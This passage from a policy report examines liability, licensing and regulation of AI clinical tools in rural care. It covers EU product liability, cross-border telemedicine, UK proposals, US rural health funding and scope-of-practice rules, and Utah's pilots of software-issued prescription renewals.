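The patient would first have to show that his claim is plausible. The clinic's record of a "low risk" rating and the hospital's record of a heart attack that night should be enough, perhaps with a cardiologist's opinion that the first results were worrying. He could then ask for the developer's test results, complaints from other clinics and the log of his own visit.

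One wrong rating would not prove a defect, so a claimant would look for a pattern of errors. Suppose that the developer advertised a miss rate of 5%, but its files showed 15% for patients who had only one early blood test. People are entitled to expect a warning about the higher rate, and a remote clinic that can run only one test is a foreseeable user. The claimant could also rely on a 2015 judgment about pacemakers, in which the Court of Justice held that a device could be defective because its model had an abnormal risk of failure, without proof that the device itself was faulty. A tool's excess errors in a known group of patients look like similar evidence, although the judgment did not concern software.

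If the developer's files were unclear, the claimant could invoke the rule on complex products. He would then have to show only that a defect was likely, without explaining how the model reached its rating. If the developer refused to hand over the files, the court would presume the defect.

Causation in this case requires that the rating influenced the decision to send him home and that an earlier transfer would have reduced the damage to his heart. A court could presume both, since untreated heart damage is a typical result of a falsely low rating. The developer's best reply would probably be that the hospital was a ninety-minute journey away.

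The clinicians' role would protect the developer much less than it did in the American *Sampson* case. Under the directive, a company's liability to the patient is not reduced because someone else contributed to the harm, and a licence that leaves every decision to the clinician cannot exclude that liability. If the patient's losses are €400,000 and the clinicians were mostly to blame, but the defect was also a cause, he can recover the full amount from the developer, which may then seek a contribution from the clinicians under national law.

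The developer might argue that nobody could have discovered the defect in 2027. This would be hard to argue if a routine comparison of patients who had one blood test with those who had two would have revealed it, or if published research had already warned that models trained in cities may perform worse elsewhere.

The directive does not cover the nurse practitioner, the physician or, in most circumstances, the clinic, because using a product to treat someone is a service. An injured patient would have to prove negligence under national law. A clinic could become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modified the tool, for example by retraining the model. Some countries go further. In 2011 the Court of Justice allowed France to keep a rule that makes public hospitals liable without fault when defective equipment injures a patient. If French courts applied that rule to software, a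 patient there could recover damages from the hospital without suing the developer.

### Remote care counts as taking place where the clinician is

Under the EU's 2011 directive on patients' rights in cross-border care, telemedicine takes place in the country where the provider is established, whereas American law treats a video visit as taking place where the patient is. A physician in Germany treating a patient at a clinic in rural Austria would therefore follow German professional rules and would not need an Austrian licence.

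The Court of Justice set the limits of this rule on 11 September 2025 in case C-115/24. A dentist in Austria had worked with a German company that supplied clear plastic aligners for straightening teeth. The dentist examined patients in person, and the company provided its part of the treatment remotely. The Austrian Dental Association sued because the company had no Austrian permission to practise dentistry.

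The court held that telemedicine means care supplied only through information and communication technology, by a provider who is not in the same place as the patient. According to Pinsent Masons, a law firm, the remote parts of a complex treatment can count as telemedicine even if other parts take place in person. The dentist's own examinations remained under Austrian law. *Cross-border telemedicine*, a working paper from TU Dresden, states that a provider may offer remote care across the EU under its home country's professional and patient-safety rules.

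In the chest-pain visit, the nurse practitioner's examination would likewise follow Austrian law and the physician's video advice German law. But the physician works regularly for the clinic under a contract, and the dental case left a related question open. Mason Hayes & Curran explain that the Austrian court still had to decide whether the German company's contract with the dentist meant it was established in Austria. If so, Austrian restrictions could apply, provided they were justified and proportionate.

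Rural patients get a wider choice of specialists without waiting for them to obtain a second licence. However, a complaint about a physician's licence goes to an authority in another country, possibly in another language. The 2011 directive reduces the financial risk by requiring each country to have a system of liability insurance, or an equivalent guarantee, for treatment on its territory. Compensation claims can also follow different rules from licensing. Injury claims outside contract normally fall under the law of the country where the injury happened, so an Austrian court could judge a German physician's advice by Austrian negligence law.

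The cross-border rule may have only a modest effect, because most remote care for rural Europeans probably comes from doctors in their own country, where the rule changes nothing. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), national rules, for example in Germany, also still set narrow limits on telemedicine. The cross-border rule is most useful to people who live near a border or share a language with a neighbouring country.

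### Britain's commission on AI in healthcare

Britain left the EU before any of the three laws took effect. Its device rules are still based on the EU's older directives, and its Consumer Protection Act 1987 follows the 1985 product liability law, with the same uncertainty about software. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, began a review of product liability in 2025.

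The device regulator, the MHRA, set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025. Its remit included how to divide liability for harm (UK Human Rights Blog, *National Commission calls for evidence on the regulation of AI in healthcare*, 2026). The commission's call for evidence received 761 responses, and 73% of respondents thought the current framework was not sufficient to ensure safety and performance (HTN, *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation*, 2026). The respondents were not a representative sample, but they included many people who work with the rules.

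The commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares the central proposal to learner drivers' L-plates. A new AI model would first be used with patients under close supervision and receive fuller authorisation only after performing well in real use. The commission also wants continuous monitoring, a public record of safety problems with each device and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA.

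HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that, under the present system, many AI products are in class I on their developers' own declaration, so the regulator knows little about their risks. The commission thinks some of them need more oversight before anyone uses them. The EU tried to remove the same weakness with its stricter classes in 2021.

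On liability, the commission recommended that contracts between manufacturers and health providers set out which risks each must control, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". It also asked the health department to bring organisations together to ensure that patients have access to redress. Neither recommendation would change who must pay when a tool contributes to an injury. The government had not adopted the proposals when they were published, but has promised a formal response.

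Berz argues in more legal detail for moving part of the burden from clinicians to those who design, approve and endorse AI systems. Under the test from *Bolam* (1957), English courts do not find a doctor negligent for following a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. Since *Bolitho* (1997), that opinion must also be logical. In *Marriott* (1999), a court found it indefensible not to refer a patient who had a small chance of grave harm. By that reasoning, any clinician who sent the chest-pain patient home would find the decision hard to defend, whatever the tool's rating.

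Berz argues that a doctor should have a duty to use a tool or follow its output only after a responsible institution has endorsed it, with enough information about how its developer tested it, and only if the doctor can interpret the individual result. Better average performance alone should not create that duty. If a company or hospital controls evidence and fails to keep or disclose it, the court should be willing to draw conclusions against that party. The doctor would remain accountable for the final decision.

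This would help a rural clinician more than a general instruction to use judgment, because endorsement is something she can check.

### Allowances for small and rural providers

The EU laws make many concessions to small companies, but mostly to developers. Under the AI Act, small developers can submit simpler technical documents and get priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where they can test systems under official supervision. The July 2026 changes extended these measures to firms with fewer than 750 employees, subject to financial limits. The Product Liability Directive lets the manufacturer of a finished product agree not to reclaim compensation from a small company that made one of its software components. Such an agreement does not affect the patient's own claim against the component maker.

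A private clinic with five employees also counts as a small enterprise, which lowers its maximum fine under the AI Act. The 2026 changes also softened the duty to train staff about AI, so employers must support their learning but need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge. The clinic is still not exempt from human oversight, monitoring or record-keeping, and none of the three laws has separate rules for rural care. A clinic's remoteness matters only indirectly, when a developer defines the setting a tool is meant for or a court decides what safety people could expect there.

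The British proposals offer small providers a toolkit for judging whether they are ready to use AI and a shared collection of other providers' methods. Staged authorisation could still put small providers at a disadvantage. The commission expects the early users to be providers that can show they are ready, and these are likely to be large hospitals with their own technical staff. Rural patients would then get new tools later, and the evidence for full authorisation would again come mostly from elsewhere. The MHRA could avoid this by requiring some of the first sites to be small and remote, and by paying for the monitoring those sites cannot do themselves.

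## 2025 and 2026: rural health money tied to licensing and scope-of-practice changes

Small, remote providers in Britain would need funding to test new AI tools. The United States already has a fund for rural care, the Rural Health Transformation Program, which gives states $50 billion over five years. Many states are spending part of it on AI tools, although Congress did not create it to test AI. CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare and this fund, also uses some of the money to reward states that loosen their licensing and scope-of-practice laws.

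Section 71401 of the 2025 budget law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, created the programme. The law also cuts Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Kim and Sandalow (2026), in *Federal Policy Priorities To Strengthen Rural Health*, cite an estimate that rural communities will lose $137 billion in federal Medicaid money over a decade, so the fund would offset a little over a third of the loss.

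CMS distributes $10 billion a year. It divides half equally, which gives each state $100 million, and the other half based on the points each state scores. First-year awards ranged from $147 million for New Jersey to $281 million for Texas, according to *Rural Health Transformation Program* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

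### How the points work

CMS's *Rural Health Transformation Program* (2025), the notice inviting states to apply, sets out the scoring. Half of the points depend on facts such as a state's rural population and land area, which CMS measured once. The other half depend on a state's projects and policies, which CMS rescores every year. Four of these factors matter most for remote care and AI. Each dollar figure below is the factor's weight multiplied by the $5 billion that CMS distributes by points each year.

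| Factor | Weight | Worth per year, all states | What earns points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensure compacts | 1.75% | $87.5 million | Joining compacts for physicians, nurses, emergency medical staff, psychologists and physician assistants |
| Scope of practice | 1.75% | $87.5 million | Wider scope for nurse practitioners, physician assistants, pharmacists and dental hygienists |
| Remote care | 3.75% | $187.5 million | Half for projects, half for policies on Medicaid payment and licensing |
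| Technology for patients | 3.75% | $187.5 million | Projects such as symptom checkers and AI chatbots |

For compacts and scope of practice, CMS scores each profession from 0 to 100 and takes the average. A state gets 100 for nurse practitioners if it allows them "full practice", 50 for "reduced" and 0 for "restricted". CMS takes these categories from the American Association of Nurse Practitioners, which campaigns for full practice. The remote-care policies are easier to satisfy because any exception to in-state licensing, however narrow, earns full marks for that item.

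A state that promises to change a law by the end of 2027 gets half credit immediately and full credit when it enacts the change. For example, if the average state scores 70 on licensing compacts, a state that raises its score from 50 to 70 by joining the physician compact gains about $490,000 a year. The promise alone is worth about $245,000 a year. These sums are small compared with the average award of $200 million. Together, the policies on compacts, scope of practice and remote care determine less than 3% of the fund.

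If the state breaks its promise, its points for that policy fall to zero and CMS recovers the money it paid for them. In the example, CMS would have made three annual awards before the deadline, so the state would owe roughly $740,000. The state has 90 days after CMS notifies it to correct a violation. It cannot challenge the decision in court, and the recovered money goes to the US Treasury, not to other states' clinics.

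A governor's office promises the policy change, but usually only the legislature can enact it. Half a million dollars is unlikely to persuade a legislature that has resisted a licensing compact for years. The rest of the award probably gives CMS more influence, because the agency also approves how states spend it. Tribble and Zionts (2026), in *Backed by Threat of Clawbacks, Feds Wield Tight Grip*, report that CMS rejected Maine's plan to help pay for treating uninsured, low-income patients.

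### What states promised and what they have done

CMS has published short summaries of the states' applications. Of the first ten states alphabetically, three promised to join compacts, three promised wider scope of practice, two promised policy changes on remote patient monitoring, and three made no policy promises.

Alaska made the most promises. It promised to pursue all five compacts, widen the scope of practice of pharmacists and dental hygienists, and have Medicaid pay for remote monitoring. It also promised several policies unrelated to licensing, such as a school fitness test. Arkansas promised to join the physician compact and widen pharmacists' scope of practice. Arizona promised to join the compacts for physician assistants and emergency medical staff by 2028.

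California, Colorado and Florida promised no licensing or scope-of-practice changes. Colorado and Florida had already passed laws to join the physician and nurse compacts, while California belonged to neither in 2025. None of the ten summaries mentions nurse practitioners by name, though Delaware promised wider scope for "several providers". Alaska and Arizona had no need to mention them, since both states already let nurse practitioners work without a physician's supervision.

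It is harder to tell how many promises legislatures have since turned into law. Kim and Sandalow note that by July 2026 CMS had not published the states' final plans or its decisions on changes to them. New compact laws are also weak evidence that the points lead states to change their laws. North Carolina entered the physician compact in January 2026, but its governor had signed the law on 1 July 2025, three days before President Trump signed the federal budget law.

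CMS was due to set the second-year awards by 31 October 2026. Tribble, Zionts and Sable-Smith (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Delays Awards Slated To Improve Rural America’s Health* that CMS told states it needed more time. CMS said in *Trump Administration Announces $10 Billion in Second Year of Rural Health Transformation* (2026), published on 9 November, that the awards partly reflected states' progress on their plans and policies. It gave the school fitness test and nutrition courses for physicians as examples of such policies.

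The awards changed little in the second year. They now range from $142 million for New Jersey to $281 million for Texas, according to *Rural Health Transformation Program distributions Year 2* (McBride, 2026). California, Colorado and Florida each lost between 1% and 3%, while Delaware gained about 2%. But Arkansas, which had made five promises, also lost slightly. CMS rescored projects at the same time, so the changes do not show how much a promise affected a state's award.

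Awards per rural resident vary widely between states. Twelve states received less than $100 and eight received more than $500, according to KFF's *Second-Year Rural Health Fund Awards Per Rural Resident Continue to Vary Widely* (2026). McBride puts Rhode Island's figure at almost $1,500. States with the most rural residents generally get the least per resident, so they have the least money per clinic to train staff or test tools. *Democrats Demand Answers From Oz After Delay in $50B Rural Health Awards* (Tribble, 2026) reported on 20 November that 18 Democrats in Congress had written to CMS head Mehmet Oz about an "alarming lack of public transparency".

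### The AI projects and what states must report

All 50 states plan to spend some of the rural health money on technology. Arkansas proposed conversational AI to monitor and coach patients, Connecticut proposed a shared platform for predictive analytics, and Alaska wants more clinicians to adopt telehealth and AI. States may also put up to 10% of their award or $20 million a year, whichever is less, into funds for technology start-ups. Tribble (2026) reported in *States Bet Big on Rural Health Startups, With a Silicon Valley Twist* that Louisiana's call for ideas drew more than 200 pitches for $250,000 to $3 million each.

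Federal leaders have encouraged this. KFF Health News' *Rural Health Payout* reports that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told senators that AI nurses could give rural patients "concierge care", and that Oz favours AI avatars that connect rural patients to mental health services. An Oregon law in force since January 2026 bars software from using nursing titles, so a company could not call its product an "AI nurse" there.

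Every year, states must report how many people each project served, how it performed on its chosen measures and how they spent the money. From 2028, a project's score will also depend on measurable benefits. For patient technology, these can be better access, better health or lower costs. A project need not show all three, so a chatbot could earn points because many people used it, even if nobody had checked how often it missed an emergency.

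Reviewers score proposals on strategy, work plan, outcomes, projected impact and whether the project can continue after the funding ends. None of these criteria covers how accurate an AI tool is or who is responsible for its errors. GAO found that CMS's monitoring plans were generally consistent with the federal grant requirements it checked, but its main findings concern progress towards goals, audits and site visits, not AI or liability. A state could report every figure CMS asks for without settling whether the clinic or the developer should pay when an AI error injures a patient.

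A state that buys a tool for 40 clinics has far more bargaining power than a clinic with five employees. Its contract could require the developer to test the tool on rural patients, report errors to every clinic and pay for losses that wrong outputs cause. The state could also pool the clinics' results to check the tool's accuracy.

### Acting on AI advice outside one's usual competence

A new decision-support tool can advise a nurse practitioner on almost any condition, but it does not change what she may legally do. State law sets the outer limit for her profession. Her training and certification narrow that limit, so a nurse practitioner certified in family care may not manage chemotherapy even in a state with full practice authority. Her employer's policies may narrow it further.

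Since September 2025, a Texas statute has allowed practitioners to use AI to help with diagnosis or treatment only while acting within the scope of their licence, and using AI does not widen that scope. Practitioners must also review records that the AI creates and tell patients about its use. Few states have as direct a rule, but ordinary licensing law usually leads to the same result, because boards look at the training of the person who acted rather than the quality of the advice they received.

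If a tool suggests a new insulin dose for a patient with diabetes, a family nurse practitioner can normally prescribe it. If the tool suggests a new chemotherapy dose for a patient whose oncologist is three hours away, she is not allowed to prescribe it, even if the suggestion is right, but she can send it to the oncologist.

The difficult cases involve conditions that her licence covers but she has rarely treated. A nursing board would normally ask whether her education and experience prepared her to treat the patient safely. Scope-of-practice statutes generally don't address whether a tool can make up for missing experience. Her lawyer could say that clinicians have always filled gaps with textbooks and calls to colleagues. The board could reply that she needs enough knowledge to notice a wrong answer. The study in Kano, Nigeria, supports the board's position, since the health workers were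 barely better than chance at picking out the useful advice.

Whether a clinician exceeds her scope of practice also depends on what the tool advises. A nurse practitioner who follows a recommendation to send a patient to hospital is almost never exceeding her scope, because recognising the limits of one's competence is part of every clinician's job. If she follows a "low risk" rating and sends the patient home, she is making the diagnostic judgment herself. Boards could write a simple rule that lets any clinician act on advice to refer a patient but requires competence to assess the condition before acting on a low-risk rating.

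Pharmacists have less freedom to prescribe, because many states limit them to listed drugs or conditions. Idaho, among the most permissive states, lets pharmacists prescribe for conditions that need no new diagnosis, minor conditions that usually clear up by themselves, conditions for which a simple laboratory test can guide the decision, and some emergencies. Federal law must treat the test as simple enough to need little oversight. An AI tool that identifies shingles from a photograph of a rash is not such a test, because it does not analyse a sample from the body. The pharmacist could use it to decide whether to send the patient to a clinician, but not as the legal basis for a prescription.

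A clinician who goes beyond her scope of practice risks discipline, and her insurer may not pay. She may also face a stricter test in a malpractice case, because some courts hold a generalist who does a specialist's work to the specialist's standard of care. Using a decision-support tool with a good record would not change which standard applies.

### Whether a tool can supervise

More than half the states give nurse practitioners full practice authority. The others require a continuing relationship with a physician, known in law as collaboration, delegation or supervision. In Texas, for example, a nurse practitioner who prescribes needs a written agreement with a physician that provides for chart reviews and at least monthly meetings.

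A decision-support tool cannot take the physician's place in such an agreement. These laws call for a licensed physician, who accepts duties and whom a board can discipline. A clinic in a restricted state that replaced its supervising physician with software would be breaking the law, even if the software checked every chart and the physician had checked only one in ten. (Some states are considering whether AI could hold a licence of its own, which is a separate question.)

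It is less clear how much supervision a physician may leave to software. A physician could reasonably use a tool to pick out the charts with the most worrying results. Reading only an AI summary of notes that another AI program wrote is harder to justify, because an error in the notes would carry over into the summary. Most supervision statutes do not say what a physician must read. They also do not require the agreement to name the AI tools the nurse practitioner uses, so a supervisor may not know about them.

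This affects liability because a supervisor can be liable for the other professional's mistake. If the nurse practitioner in the chest-pain case worked in a restricted state, the patient might be able to sue a fifth defendant, the physician who signed her agreement. The patient could argue that the physician should have asked how she used the tool and told her never to discharge a patient with chest pain based on its rating. A sensible agreement would list the tools in use and the symptoms that require a phone call, whatever the rating.

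### What federal rules require of a rural health clinic

Wider state scope does not free every clinic from the need for a physician. Many rural clinics hold Medicare certification as a "rural health clinic", which brings special payment rates and its own staffing rules, in 42 CFR Part 491. These rules apply even in states with full practice. They require:

- at least one physician, and at least one nurse practitioner or physician assistant
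- a nurse practitioner, physician assistant or certified nurse-midwife available for at least half of the clinic's opening hours
- a physician who gives medical direction, supervises the clinical staff and periodically reviews patient records
- written policies that list the conditions for which staff must consult a physician or refer the patient

If a physician does not direct the clinic full time, the Medicare statute requires the clinic to have an arrangement with one who is available for consultations, referrals and help with emergencies. In 2014, CMS dropped its requirement that the physician visit at least every two weeks, so a physician can now do most of this work remotely unless state law requires more.

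A licensing compact may help these clinics more than a wider scope of practice would. Even if a state stops requiring physician supervision, the federal requirement still applies, and a compact makes it easier to find a physician in another state who can meet it.

The rules do not mention AI, but the required policies are an obvious place to address it. A policy could require staff to call a physician about any adult with new chest pain, whatever rating the software gives. The nurse practitioner made that call anyway, but a policy could also have required a transfer to hospital, which might have saved the patient's heart muscle. A clinic that ignores its own policy takes a legal risk, though, because the patient's lawyer can show that staff broke the clinic's rule.

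A physician and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant must help write the policies, and the clinic must review them at least every two years. A developer may update its software several times in that period, so the clinic would do better to review its policy whenever the tool changes, although no federal rule requires this.

### The argument over wider scope

CMS defends its scoring by arguing that rural areas are short of clinicians and that states can change the law faster than they can train physicians. With such a change, a nurse practitioner who already lives in a rural county could open a practice without paying a physician to sign an agreement. The AMA objects to awarding points for scope-of-practice changes, arguing that physicians should lead care teams because their training is much longer, and that rural patients should not have to accept less expert care. The AMA supports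 the licensing compact for physicians, so compacts are largely outside the dispute.

Supporters of wider scope have good evidence on routine care. In a trial published in 2000, Mary Mundinger and colleagues randomly assigned 1,316 patients in New York to a nurse practitioner or a physician for primary care. After six months, the two groups were in similar health. The economists Jeffrey Traczynski and Victoria Udalova found that after states let nurse practitioners practice independently, more adults had routine check-ups and patients made fewer emergency visits for conditions that good primary care can manage.

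The AMA's side can cite a 2022 working paper by David Chan and Yiqun Chen on emergency departments run by the Veterans Health Administration, where nurse practitioners could treat patients without a physician's supervision. Which clinician a patient saw depended largely on who was on duty, so assignment was nearly random. Chan and Chen found that nurse practitioners' patients stayed 11% longer and had 20% more preventable hospital admissions within 30 days than physicians' patients. They also found that performance varied so widely within each profession that a randomly chosen nurse practitioner would outperform a randomly chosen physician 38% of the time.

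These findings are compatible because managing blood pressure over six months is a different task from deciding within an hour whether chest pain is dangerous. The evidence supports wide scope of practice for continuing care and quick access to a physician in a possible emergency. But the emergency departments in the study had physicians, and many rural clinics have none. If supervision rules keep a clinic from opening, local patients may have no care nearby, and none of these studies shows that this would make them safer.

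Wider scope of practice also seems unlikely to fix the rural shortage of specialists. According to CMS, urban areas have 1.3 times as many primary care physicians relative to their population as rural areas, but 8.8 times as many specialists. Nurse practitioners in primary care can help with the smaller shortage, but the larger one calls for remote specialists, who need portable licences.

The evidence that portable licences add staff is weaker than their supporters suggest. Christina DePasquale and Kevin Stange studied the compact for registered nurses and found no sign that it increased the number of nurses at work or their movement between states, even in counties on a state border. Their study mostly covered in-person work, and a portable licence may matter more to a physician who treats patients by video. But a licence to practise in another state doesn't give a cardiologist more time,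 so some of the remote hours that one rural clinic gains may be hours that patients elsewhere lose.

AI could strengthen the case for or against widening scope of practice. The Kenyan tool reduced errors among clinicians with less training than physicians, which suggests that similar tools might narrow the gap that Chan and Chen found. But a nurse practitioner working alone might have nobody to correct her when the tool is wrong. Researchers could test this by comparing supervised and independent nurse practitioners who use the same tool. Until they do, a state that widens scope because it expects AI to make the change safe is relying on an untested assumption.

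### What a compact settles in the chest-pain case

Suppose that the remote physician had obtained a licence in the patient's state through the physician compact.

| Question | Does the compact settle it? |
|---|---|
| May the physician treat this patient? | Yes, with a full licence in his state |
| Which boards can discipline the physician? | Yes, the board of each state that issued a licence |
| May the nurse practitioner assess and discharge him? | No, her own state's scope law decides |
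| Which state's malpractice law applies? | No |
| Was the advice good enough? | No |
| May the two clinicians rely on the tool? | No |

The physician would no longer have to argue that the call was only a consultation or play down their role in the decision. They would also no longer risk penalties or the loss of insurance cover for unlicensed practice.

The compact places medical practice where the patient is for licensing, but not for malpractice compensation. A court would choose the malpractice law under its own state's rules, which usually favour the place of the injury or the state most closely connected with the case. Here that would very probably be the patient's state. The choice can greatly affect the damages, because some states cap them and others do not. If the physician's contract with the clinic names another state's law, that clause governs disputes between the physician and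 the clinic but does not bind the patient.

The patient would still have to prove that the physician's advice was negligent. The compact has no rule on AI, so each board applies its own state's law. If the patient's state required clinicians to tell patients about AI, the physician would have to do so for this visit, even if the physician's home state had no such requirement.

The five compacts that CMS scores include the one for registered nurses but not the one for advanced practice nurses, so a state earns no points for letting nurse practitioners work across its borders.

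Kim and Sandalow want Congress to go further and let clinicians treat existing patients by telehealth in any state. The boy in the New Jersey case could then have talked to his cancer specialist in Massachusetts by video. Such a law would not have covered the man with chest pain, because he had never met the physician before that call.

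## 2026: US states test AI that acts without a clinician

A licensure compact helps a physician treat patients in more states, but it doesn't cover software. In 2026 Utah began testing software that does part of a prescriber's job without a licence. Supporters hope it will reach rural patients who cannot get an appointment, and lawmakers in other states have considered licensing such services. But as of early November, a clinician still approved every request in Utah's best-known pilot.

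### How Utah waived its own rules

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024, inside the state's Department of Commerce. The office can sign a "regulatory mitigation agreement" with a company. Under the agreement, the company reports its results and the state promises not to penalise it, for a limited time, for breaking particular rules. The agency that regulates the company's industry must also agree, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. For medicine, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing.

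The first such agreement on prescribing was with Doctronic, which runs a health chatbot and a video service with physicians. The parties signed it in October 2025, and Utah announced it on 6 January 2026. Under the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the division will not pursue Doctronic for unlicensed practice when its software authorises the renewal of an existing prescription. It also will not discipline a clinician who is only the named prescriber on a renewal and has no direct contact with the patient. Every month, Doctronic must report how many requests the software accepted and refused, how often physicians agreed with it, and any complaints. Either side can end the agreement at any time.

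Injured patients can still sue, because the agreement waives penalties but not compensation claims. However, the Utah physician whose name is on the prescription would not answer to a licensing authority for that renewal, even though the Federation of State Medical Boards holds physicians responsible for the AI they use. The agreement also excuses Doctronic from the usual telehealth duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients, although the company says it logs every decision.

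A state can waive only its own rules. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) notes that federal law technically does not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. If the FDA changed its position, Utah's agreement would not protect Doctronic.

### The Doctronic pilot

A patient who wants a renewal proves their identity through an outside verification service and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software compares the photograph with records in Surescripts, a database of dispensed prescriptions. The patient then answers questions about the condition, side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. If the answers fit the software's guidelines, it approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can also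 ask for a physician, and the pharmacist can see that AI produced the renewal.

The agreement sets out three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a Utah physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, the software sends renewals directly, and a physician reviews each one afterwards.
3. After that, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month.

A clinician approves each request only in the first phase. In the second phase, the software would become autonomous clinical AI, and a patient could take the medicine home before a physician had looked at the case.

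The list of drugs has about 190 entries, including contraceptives and common treatments for high blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes, asthma and depression. The software may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) says the list also excludes injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

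That last exclusion is less strict than it sounds. The same memo recommends a recent blood test before the software renews chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug on the list, and current laboratory results before it renews apixaban or two other drugs that prevent clots. It also recommends removing flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, from the list after members of the state's pharmacy and medical boards raised concerns. The original list also included nitroglycerin, which people take for chest pain from heart disease. A patient who needs it more often than before may be close to a heart attack, so a request for more can be a warning sign.

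Insurance is a weak point in the Doctronic agreement, which requires adequate "financial resources" but sets no minimum cover. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's application form, *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*, asks companies to describe resources such as liability insurance. Doctronic said at the launch that it had bought malpractice insurance for the AI. But in May the state found that the company's terms of service said it could not be liable for malpractice and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The memo recommended deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for AI renewals. A patient harmed before that change might have had to challenge the terms in court, despite the state's assurance that every remedy remained.

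### The medical board asks the state to stop

On 20 April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the licensing division, called for the immediate suspension of the pilot in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They said they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that every renewal is a chance to reassess the patient, adjust the dose and look for side effects, and that patients who keep renewing without such a review could stay on the wrong treatment "for months or years".

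The state refused the next day. The heads of the division and the AI office said in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that practising clinicians had vetted the plan, that the software asks the questions a physician would ask, and that patients must still see a clinician at regular intervals, in person or remotely. Their main point was that a physician was reviewing every renewal. They invited the board to examine the data and future proposals, and suggested that its members should have acted through a public meeting.

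The argument about physician review answers only part of the board's objection. Patients were reasonably safe in April, but the first phase is meant to justify ending that review, and the board was objecting to what comes afterwards. It is also hard to see why the state did not consult its own medical board before the launch, since the members would have cost it nothing and could have raised the concerns about flecainide months earlier.

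### What the pilot has shown so far

The published results are limited. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents in about the first three months of operation. When the software and the physicians disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk to the patient as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible vulnerabilities, but the office thought typical users were unlikely to be harmed. The office had no robust evidence of benefit, because most measures of benefit are part of the later phases.

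The pilot had not reached those phases by 4 November, when *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reported that a licensed practitioner still authorised every request. The agreement's original 12 months ended in late October, so the state has presumably used its option to extend. Progress may be slow because few patients have signed up or because the results have not yet satisfied the state. Nobody has yet measured how Doctronic's renewals turn out when no physician checks them first.

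Doctronic's main evidence before the pilot was a study of 500 urgent-care video visits, co-written by its chief executive. The software's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Deseret News (2026) reported that the publicity featured the 99.2% figure. But urgent care is a different task from renewing a repeat prescription for a heart drug, and agreement with a clinician does not show that the patient did well. By contrast, the FDA required a trial in primary care clinics before it authorised the retinal device IDx-DR.

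The pilot is also too small to detect rare harms. If physicians check 250 renewals and find no dangerous errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. If they check 1,250 and find none, it could still be as high as about 0.24%, or 240 dangerous errors per 100,000 renewals. Sampling in the third phase would not help much. If the software handles 1,000 renewals a month and makes two dangerous errors, a physician who reads a random 5% of the renewals has about a 10% chance of seeing at least one of them.

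### From renewals to first prescriptions

In the spring, Utah signed a second renewal agreement, this one with the mental health company Legion Health. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the agreement excludes benzodiazepines and antipsychotics, and the software must hand over to a clinician at any sign of suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy. In October the state added three more pilots, for acne treatment, prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026).

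The acne pilot goes further than Doctronic's because the software examines the patient and starts a new drug. The patient scans their face with an app from Nolla Health, which costs $4.99 a month, and enters a medical history. The software scores the acne and chooses from eight treatments, all applied to the skin. It refers severe or complex cases to a doctor (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). Doctors review the first 100 prescriptions before the pharmacy receives them, review the next 400 weekly after the pharmacy receives them, and then check at least 10% each month (TechSpot, 2026, *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients*). No results had appeared by early December.

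Utah seems to have learned from the earlier dispute over small print. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from disclaiming or limiting its liability for harm from the software's output. The office must also see the terms of service before the launch.

Acne is a sensible place to start. Nolla's chief executive says the side effects are limited to irritation or dryness where the patient applies the drug, so an error should rarely be dangerous. But because the risk is low, success would be weak evidence that AI can safely prescribe drugs that can cause bleeding or kidney damage. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, said that with the Doctronic pilot, Utah had in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human. According to Sunil, Bressman and other experts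 do not necessarily oppose AI prescribing, but want it to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors.

In November Utah posted a draft law that would replace these one-off agreements with permanent rules, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026).

### The Cicero bill: licensing the company as a provider

The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by the technology investor Joe Lonsdale, wants states to issue full licences. In *The AI Clinical Services Act*, the institute argues that consumer health apps already give advice with almost no oversight, and that if software acts like a doctor, the state should license, insure and regulate the service like one. The institute's earlier memo, *AI Medical Services Act* (2026), says licensing would let companies offer care without waiting years for federal device clearance.

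Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) sets out the main terms of the September version:

- **Who holds the licence.** The state licenses a company to provide clinical services through AI, including diagnosis and prescribing with no human review of each case.
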